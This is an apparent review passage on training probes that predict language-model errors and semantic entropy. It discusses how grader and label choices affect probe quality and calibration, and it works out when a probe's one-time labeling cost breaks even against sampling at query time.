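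Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared graders by training probes for Qwen-3-8B on three short-answer datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA (questions about obscure entities). The correctness labels came from ROUGE, which measures word overlap; AlignScore, a model that scores whether one text supports another; or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite acting as a judge. The judge's labels consistently produced the highest AUROC across many kinds of probe input, including hidden states, attention patterns and output probabilities. The researchers recommend against using word overlap to make labels.

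The strength of this evidence depends on who graded the test answers. If the judge graded them for every probe, the probes trained on its labels also gained from sharing its mistakes. If each probe was trained and tested on the same grader's labels, the results show only that the judge's verdicts are easier to predict from a model's internal state than a word-overlap score is. That would still suggest that the judge's labels are less arbitrary, but not that probes trained on them detect errors better.

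The choice of grader may also explain part of the best-known finding about semantic entropy probes, that they detect errors on new datasets better than accuracy probes do. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, and long answers with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For Llama-2-70B, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC advantage over the accuracy probe was 0.079 with short answers and 0.022 with long ones. A poor grader for short answers would produce this difference by giving the accuracy probe worse labels. Other changes between the two settings might also produce it, including answer length, the grouping model and the number of training questions.

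Kossen and colleagues mention noise in correctness labels as one possible reason for the advantage. They also suggest that accuracy probes learn features tied to one dataset, such as a subject area on which the model does well. A better grader would reduce the label noise but wouldn't stop a probe from learning such features. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers, and their accuracy probe still did worse on NQ than the probe trained on their soft labels.

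### How many labels a probe needs

Training on more questions can average out random label errors, so the value of cleaner labels depends on how many questions a probe needs. Srey and colleagues varied the number of correctness labels and found that, for Qwen-3-8B, probes became useful with roughly 128 to 256 labeled examples, and more examples brought only modest gains for informative inputs such as the hidden state at the last token.

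That is far fewer than the 2,000 questions Kossen and colleagues used for short answers. If 256 clean labels are enough, the earlier bound for random flips would raise the number to about 520 with 15% errors and 1,600 with 30%. On this rough estimate, random errors in ten-sample labels wouldn't be the main limit on a semantic entropy probe trained on 2,000 questions. The estimate assumes that entropy labels are as easy to learn as correctness labels and that errors are unrelated to the question, which isn't true of sampled labels.

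Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with small neural networks. These improved results with some weak inputs but generally did worse on new datasets, perhaps because they learned patterns specific to the training data. A more flexible probe can also fit more of the errors in its labels, so using a larger probe to compensate for noisier labels looks like a poor strategy.

### A more accurate label that trains a worse model

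*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a label closer to the truth did not train a better predictor. The predictor was a language model, not a probe, and it wrote its confidence as a number from 1 to 100 after its answer.

The researchers first trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict, from the hidden state just before an answer, whether that answer would be correct. They then sampled 20 responses to each of a set of training questions and scored them with the probe. In each response they kept for training, they replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, and they fine-tuned the base version of the model on these edited responses. In a control experiment, they instead inserted the share of correct answers among the question's 20 responses.

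One experiment compared two labels, the share of correct answers and the average probe score. It computed each label from half of the 20 responses and checked it against the accuracy in the other half, after subtracting that half's sampling error. With ten responses from Qwen3-14B, the root-mean-square error was 0.077 for the share of correct answers and 0.187 for the average probe score. With one response, the errors were 0.239 and 0.229. The error in the share of correct answers falls almost exactly as 1/√N, where N is the number of responses, as it should for an unbiased estimate. The probe's error barely falls, so most of it is bias. The average probe scores are also less extreme. They were at least 0.95 for 42% of the questions, against 58% for the share of correct answers.

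Still, the model trained on probe scores stated better-calibrated confidence. Xi and colleagues measured this by the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences over all answers. To find out why the probe's labels worked better, they also trained models on two hybrid labels. The first kept the order of the accuracy labels but used the values of the probe labels, matched by rank. The second kept the order of the probe labels and used the values of the accuracy labels. In the table, the "new datasets" results are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

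| Order of labels | Values of labels | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The less extreme values cut the calibration error on TriviaQA in half but didn't help on new datasets, where most of the improvement came from the probe's order. About 92% of the difference in Brier score between the first and third rows came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly. On these questions, the average stated confidence was still 29% for the model trained on accuracy labels, compared with 18% for the one trained on the probe's order.

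Xi and colleagues think this is because the model can learn the probe's labels more easily. The probe computes its score from the hidden state, so the score contains only information available there. A question's accuracy also depends on things the hidden state doesn't contain, which the model can only memorize for each training question. As evidence, they report that the models trained on the probe's order reproduced their training labels more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 against 0.86 to 0.87. They say the experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

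The form of the output may also matter. A language model trained to write a number learns how often each number appears, whereas a logistic probe learns the average label. Suppose half of a group of similar questions have the label 95 and the other half have 5. A probe would output 50% for all of them, which is right on average. The language model would write "95" half the time and "5" the other half, and would be wrong by 45 points each time. Less extreme labels reduce this kind of error, as do labels that vary less among similar questions.

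Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. Xi and colleagues trained a model with ConfTuner, an existing method that trains on one right-or-wrong verdict per response, the noisiest type of label. Its training loss is the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness, which is smallest when the model states the average correctness. The model's calibration error on new datasets was 0.125, close to that of the probe labels and far below the 0.227 for the accuracy labels in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact, since this model started from a different version of Qwen3-14B and Xi and colleagues trained it only once.

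The advantage of the probe labels may therefore not carry over to a probe trained on error rates, because such a probe learns the average anyway. There is still reason not to judge labels by their accuracy alone, since errors that vary randomly between similar questions can average out, and a label that is accurate for each question may contain detail that the hidden state can't predict.

Xi and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU, where guessing makes the share of correct answers less informative. Accuracy labels again had the smaller error (0.066 against 0.255) but produced the larger calibration error (0.109 against 0.023). When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer however they ordered the options, every source of confidence stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, and changing the labels didn't correct these errors.

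### What happened to a label with grouping errors

Xi and colleagues also trained a model on a label that needs no reference answers, the share of sampled responses that give the same answer. Like semantic entropy, this label depends on grouping the responses. For Qwen3-14B, it did about as well as graded accuracy, with a calibration error on new datasets of 0.236 against 0.227. For Ministral-3-8B, it did better, with an error of 0.169 against 0.251.

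The label was badly wrong for a minority of questions. On 134 of 1,000 TriviaQA test questions, the probe's score was much higher than the answer's share. The model was right 77% of the time on these questions, but the average share was only about 0.39. If a fraction a of a question's responses are correct and all belong to one group, the share averaged over all responses is at least a². Since a averages 0.77 here, the average share would then be at least about 0.59. The grouping must therefore have separated equivalent answers, unless many of these questions have several different correct answers or the grader accepted wrong ones.

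The main text of the paper says that the trained model inherits this error, but the figures in its appendix show otherwise. On these questions, the label is 0.38 below the accuracy, while the trained model's stated confidence is 0.04 above its own accuracy. So the model did not learn to be underconfident where the grouping failed, possibly because the failures have no common feature it could detect. This is encouraging for entropy labels, where wrong splits are also a common error. However, the result is for one language model on short trivia answers, and a grouping model that always splits dates or long answers would create a pattern that the trained model could learn.

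### Sample count, grouping model and temperature

Each of these five papers covers only part of the full experiment, which would vary the sample count, the grouping model and the temperature one at a time, retrain the same probe after each change and test it against cleaner labels.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev varied only the sample count, but they graded answers against references and so used no grouping model. Their test labels came from an automatic rule that they say makes occasional mistakes. Srey and colleagues varied the grader, using one greedy answer per question. Cao and colleagues varied all three settings for their teacher score but trained probes at only one combination. Xi and colleagues varied the temperature of the training responses and found a modest gain from higher temperatures, within the statistical uncertainty of their results. But changing the temperature changes the responses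 as well as the labels, and they were training a language model.

There is even less evidence for semantic entropy. Neither Kossen and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues retrained their probes on entropies computed with a different number of samples, temperature or grouping model while keeping everything else fixed. The estimate above that about 15 samples per question make the best use of a fixed budget therefore rests on assumed values, and these papers contain no probe results to test it against.

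## Whether the one-time sampling cost pays off

A semantic entropy probe detects errors less well than fresh sampling on questions from new datasets, so the main reason to train one is to save computation. Creating the training labels requires generating thousands of answers up front, and the probe then saves a few answers' worth of computation per query. A probe that screens only a few hundred questions therefore uses more computation than it saves.

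### The break-even point

A convenient unit of cost is the generation, meaning one complete answer from the language model. For each of Q training questions, the experimenter generates one greedy answer, which supplies the hidden state, and N sampled answers, which supply the entropy. The labels therefore cost Q(N + 1) generations, plus the grouping. Without a probe, the system generates N extra answers for every query. The answer that the user receives doesn't count, because the model writes it in either case. After V queries, sampling has cost NV generations, which equals the cost of the labels when

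V = Q(N + 1)/N = Q(1 + 1/N)

With 2,000 questions and ten samples per question, labeling takes 22,000 generations, and the probe saves that many after 2,200 queries. Taking more samples per question increases both the generations needed for labeling and the generations saved per query, so it barely changes the break-even point.

| Samples per question (N) | Generations for 2,000 labels | Break-even point in queries |
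|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 42,000 | 2,100 |
| 30 | 62,000 | 2,067 |

A service with 1,000 queries a day would pass the break-even point of 2,200 queries in just over two days. If Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 short-answer examples per dataset, not 2,000 across all four, the labels require 88,000 generations and the break-even point is 8,800 queries.

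The probe adds almost no computation. With five layers of Llama-2-7B as input, it needs 20,480 multiplications per answer, while the model needs roughly 7 billion to generate one token.

A probe that uses only the prompt doesn't need the greedy answer, since the model already computes the prompt's hidden state when it generates the samples. The labels then require QN generations, and the break-even point is exactly Q queries.

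The formula leaves out the cost of processing the prompt, which can be large when the answers are short. Kossen and colleagues put five example questions with answers in front of each short-answer question, so the model read far more text than it wrote. A model can process a prompt once and reuse the result for all the samples. At query time it has already done this work to answer the user, but each training question adds a new prompt. If one prompt costs as much as P generations, then

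V = Q(N + 1 + P)/N

With P = 5 and ten samples, the break-even point rises from 2,200 to 3,200 queries.

### Entailment calls

In the usual clustering procedure, each comparison takes two calls to the grouping model, one for each direction. Ten answers that all mean the same need nine comparisons, or 18 calls. If all ten differ, the second answer needs one comparison, the third two, and so on up to nine, for a total of 45 comparisons, or 90 calls. The number of calls for N answers therefore lies between 2(N − 1) and N(N − 1). Ciosek and colleagues describe it as quadratic in N, which is true of the upper limit, but it grows only linearly when the answers all agree.

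The number of calls also depends on the order of the answers. The Boulder Dam question takes 24 calls if the six Colorado answers come first, then the three Columbia answers, then the one Missouri answer, and 44 in the reverse order. Skipping the second direction whenever the first one fails can save up to half the calls.

For 2,000 questions, grouping takes between 36,000 and 180,000 calls. This doesn't delay the break-even point, because the system would also have to group the answers to every query if it sampled at query time. If grouping one question costs as much as c generations, the formula becomes

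V = Q(1 + 1/(N + c))

Expensive grouping therefore moves the break-even point closer to Q. With c = 10, it is about 2,100 queries.

When a large language model groups the answers, its calls can involve more text than the answers themselves. The prompt that Kossen and colleagues used with GPT-3.5 has about 45 tokens without the answers, and two 100-character answers add about 50. At roughly 100 tokens per call, the judge reads 1,800 to 9,000 tokens per question, although the ten answers together contain only about 250. Reading a token is cheaper than writing one, but the judge may be larger than the model under study.

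At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, grouping the answers to 1,000 training questions would cost $2 to $9. Grouping the answers to 100,000 queries would cost $180 to $900, and that cost would continue for as long as the service samples answers.

### Measured compute

Kossen and colleagues estimate that their results took about 300 GPU-hours and 310 CPU-hours on a cluster with Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. The 70-billion-parameter models needed two GPUs, while the smaller models needed only part of one. Once the training data existed, fitting the probes required only an ordinary CPU.

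The 300-hour figure is a poor estimate of the compute needed for one probe. It covers six combinations of model and answer length on four datasets, including the test questions and the methods used for comparison. But it counts only runs that finished, and it can't include the computation on OpenAI's servers for entailment judgments and grading.

McCabe and Huang estimate that generating answers took 30 to 35 GPU-hours for five language models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters on six datasets of up to 1,000 questions each. Grouping the answers took about three days of CPU time. Across nearly 30,000 model-question pairs, that averages about four seconds of GPU time and nine seconds of CPU time per pair.

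At those rates, labels for 2,000 questions would take a little over two GPU-hours and five CPU-hours, and sampling for 100,000 queries about 110 GPU-hours and 250 CPU-hours. These conversions are rough because McCabe and Huang rented shared servers, which made exact accounting difficult, and because their experiments also required an answer to grade for each question. Still, labels for models of this size appear to take little compute, and grouping can take longer than generation if it runs on a CPU.

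### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty at query time

The break-even point stays near Q only if the alternative to the probe uses as many samples as the labels did. If it uses n samples per query instead, then

V = Q(N + 1)/n

The table applies this to the 22,000 generations from the example.

| Alternative to the probe | Extra generations per query | Break-even point in queries |
|---|---|---|
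| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 10 | 2,200 |
| Adaptive sampling | 5.3 to 5.9 | 3,730 to 4,150 |
| Semantic entropy with five samples | 5 | 4,400 |
| Multiple-choice self-assessment with two samples | 2 | 11,000 |
| Probability of the answer itself | 0 | Never |

The adaptive method of Ciosek and colleagues matched ten-sample error detection with 59% of the samples according to the preprint and 53% according to the published abstract, hence the range in the table. It also requires one-time sampling on 200 training prompts per dataset to learn how many meanings questions usually have. Ciosek and colleagues had generated 100 answers to each prompt. If the method used all of them, this step took 20,000 generations per model and dataset, almost as many as the probe's labels. The probe would then break even after fewer than 400 queries. A smaller sample might be enough to learn the number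 of meanings, which would reduce the probe's advantage.

The two methods can also be combined, as Ciosek and colleagues point out. If adaptive sampling produced the labels, 2,000 questions would take between 12,600 and 13,800 generations instead of 22,000.

The self-assessment method of Cao and colleagues is a harder comparison for the probe because it did well with only two samples. It adds a step in which the model reads the candidate answers and picks one, writing only a single token. Even if this step took as much compute as a full generation, the break-even point would be about 7,300 queries. Cao and colleagues' own probes are larger than Kossen and colleagues'. With 6,972 training questions and 16 samples each, the labels took about 118,500 generations, as many as two-sample self-assessment would use on 59,000 queries.

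The last row of the table is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which it computes while writing the answer, so using it as a confidence score takes no extra computation. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, this score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy with eight samples for all seven models, by 0.027 to 0.065. Ciosek and colleagues tested other models and found that the likelihood of the answer detected errors less well than semantic entropy with five samples in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Anyone considering a probe can first compare the two scores on a few hundred graded answers. If the answer's probability does as well as sampling, saving computation is not a reason to sample labels for a probe, however many queries it will handle.

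### Long reasoning answers

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This multiplies the tokens needed for labeling and the tokens saved per query by the same factor, so the break-even number of queries stays the same. If an answer takes 5,000 tokens, labeling 2,000 questions takes 110 million tokens, and the probe then saves 50,000 tokens on every query.

The most direct evidence comes from language models used as judges, which compare two responses and reason before giving a verdict. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the verdict was correct. The best sampling-based alternative measured confidence as the share of ten verdicts that agreed, so the probe needed about a tenth of the computation.

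Their labels came from human preferences and known answers, not from repeated sampling, so each training example needed only one generation. The two training and test datasets have about 22,900 examples in total, so the labels took at most that many generations. Entropy labels from ten samples per example would have taken 252,000. When reliable references exist, correctness labels are much more attractive for long answers.

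How well these probes were calibrated depended on the questions. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the expected calibration error on correctness questions was 0.025 for the probe and 0.202 for the majority vote. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons that the probes weren't trained on, the probe had a larger error than the majority vote for five of the six models in the main comparison. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' cautious estimates, which are too low on a dataset where the judges are usually right.

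A probe on the prompt can save even more when answers are long, because the system can decline a question before the model starts to reason. If it declines 10% of queries, it saves an additional 500 tokens per query on average. That is little compared with the 50,000 tokens of sampling, but no method that needs the finished answer can save those 500 tokens.

### Retraining

Labeling is a one-time step only as long as the model and its questions stay the same. Fine-tuning changes both the model's hidden states and the answers it would give, so the probe's old weights may no longer fit, and the old entropies describe a model no longer in use. Switching to a different model always requires new labels.

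Even the best layers differ from one model to the next. For their semantic entropy probes, Kossen and colleagues used layers 28 to 32 of Llama-2-7B but layers 21 to 25 of Phi-3 Mini, which also has 32 layers. For Llama-2-70B, they used layers 76 to 80 with short answers and 74 to 78 with long ones. They chose the layers with the highest average AUROC on the datasets the probes were trained on, and they don't describe a separate validation set for this choice.

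Comparing layers requires no extra generations, because one run of the model produces the hidden states of every layer. For 2,000 questions, Llama-2-7B's hidden states take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. But a fair comparison requires labeled questions that the probe hasn't trained on. With H such questions, building a probe takes (Q + H)(N + 1) generations.

A probe may also need retraining when the domain or the prompt changes. Srey and colleagues tested probes on seven question sets in three formats (short answer, yes-no and multiple choice). Accuracy dropped clearly when they tested a probe on a different dataset of the same format, and probes were also unreliable across formats.

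They also tried asking for a one-sentence explanation before the answer on two multiple-choice sets. The model's accuracy didn't fall, but the probes generally became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. A team that rewrites its prompt therefore can't assume the probe works as well as before, even if the answers are just as good.

If a system needs separate probes for D domains and retrains all of them R times, the break-even point is

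V = (R + 1) × D × (Q + H)(N + 1)/n

Suppose a service covers three domains and updates its model every month for a year. With 2,000 training questions, 500 held-out questions and ten samples, the labels require 12 × 3 × 2,500 × 11 = 990,000 generations. The probe breaks even after 99,000 queries, or about 270 a day, if the alternative is ten samples per query, and after 495,000 queries, or about 1,360 a day, if the alternative is two. A busy public service easily exceeds these volumes, but an internal tool in a small company may not.

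Testing the old probe first can avoid some of the retraining. Fresh labels for 250 questions require 2,750 generations, an eighth of the number needed for 2,000 labels. With a balanced test set and an AUROC near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.03. Such a test would reveal a drop in AUROC of 0.1 but could easily miss one of 0.03.

Smaller training sets reduce the one-time sampling further, and the break-even point falls in proportion to Q. Srey and colleagues found 256 correctness labels sufficient for their probes. If 256 entropy labels were also enough, they would require 2,816 generations, and the break-even point against ten samples would be about 280 queries. Entropy labels are noisy, so more than 256 are probably needed.

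### Sharing a pretrained probe

Retraining would matter less if one probe served many purposes. The organization that releases a model could publish a probe with it, which would spread the 22,000 generations needed for the labels over all users. With 100 users, that would be 220 generations each.

Whether this works depends on how well a probe does on text unlike its training questions. Srey and colleagues ran a demanding test of this in June 2026. They trained linear probes only on short answers, from all seven question sets combined, then applied them to long texts about 500 people, places, works and events, without using any labels from the new task. One language model split these texts into single claims, and another judged whether each claim was true.

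For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on 256 labeled claims from biographies and computed scores that need no training, including semantic entropy with five samples. On average across the eight other domains, the best pretrained probes did about as well as the best training-free scores and needed only one generated answer. With Qwen-3-8B, the pretrained probes were among the strongest methods. With Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, training-free scores were often as good or better, and some probes barely beat chance in some domains. Srey and colleagues recommend starting with pretrained probes and optionally adding labels from the new domain.

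How well the probes transferred depended on their input. The plain hidden state was among the best inputs on familiar datasets. On new datasets, compressed inputs such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens or a measure of how much the internal signals vary lost less performance. The five concatenated layers of hidden states that Kossen and colleagues used may therefore be a poor choice for a probe meant for general use.

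Srey and colleagues trained on correctness labels, so their results don't show how well a pretrained semantic entropy probe would transfer. There is some reason to expect it to do better, since Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes lost less performance than accuracy probes on new datasets, but those tests covered only question answering.

A pretrained probe is still specific to one model. Srey and colleagues also tried passing the generated claims through a second, openly available model and applying that model's probe. This would avoid retraining whenever the first model changes, but it requires running the second model once per text. The second model's hidden states also contain no direct record of how much the first model's answers vary, so its probe can at best estimate whether the second model represents a claim as true or doubtful.

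### Training on unlabeled questions

Kossen and colleagues suggest training on unlabeled text or generated questions, but they didn't test this. Even if the questions were easy to get, labeling them would require sampling answers. With ten samples per question, 100,000 questions would take 1.1 million generations and move the break-even point to 110,000 queries.

A service can reduce the extra sampling by collecting training labels from its own queries. Suppose it starts without a probe and computes semantic entropy from ten samples for each of its first 2,000 queries. Users get full-quality uncertainty estimates, and the service stores each answer's hidden state with its entropy. It then trains a probe on these records and stops sampling. Compared with a service that always samples, it needs no extra sampling to label the training data, and it starts saving computation at query 2,001.

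The training questions would also match the queries in domain and prompt format, which removes one cause of retraining. The arrangement suits a service that would sample anyway. A service that would otherwise use no uncertainty estimate still needs 20,000 extra generations for the first 2,000 queries. The arrangement also suits short factual questions better than requests such as "write a poem", which have many acceptable answers.

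### Saving compute and matching the teacher

All of these break-even points treat the probe and the sampling method as equally good, which they usually aren't. To compare them fairly, an operator has to put a price on the errors that the probe misses and sampling would catch. Let m be the number of such errors per query and e the cost of one of them, in generations. Then the probe saves only N − me per query, and

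V = Q(N + 1)/(N − me)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and sampling flags 120 of them while the probe flags 110, with the same number of false alarms. The probe misses ten more errors, so m is 0.01, and it saves 10,000 generations, or 1,000 for each additional miss. If catching an error is worth 500 generations, the break-even point doubles to 4,400 queries. If it is worth 1,000 or more, sampling is better however many queries there are. Catching a wrong answer might be worth almost nothing in a trivia game, but catching a wrong drug dose could be worth far more than generating 1,000 short answers.

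An operator can also combine the two methods, using the probe on every query and sampling only for those it rates as most uncertain. If the system samples for 20% of queries, it generates an average of two extra answers per query, eight fewer than if it sampled for all of them, and breaks even after 2,750 queries. Sampling can correct false alarms among the flagged answers, but it can't catch errors the probe missed. To catch more of those, the operator would have to lower the probe's threshold and sample more often.
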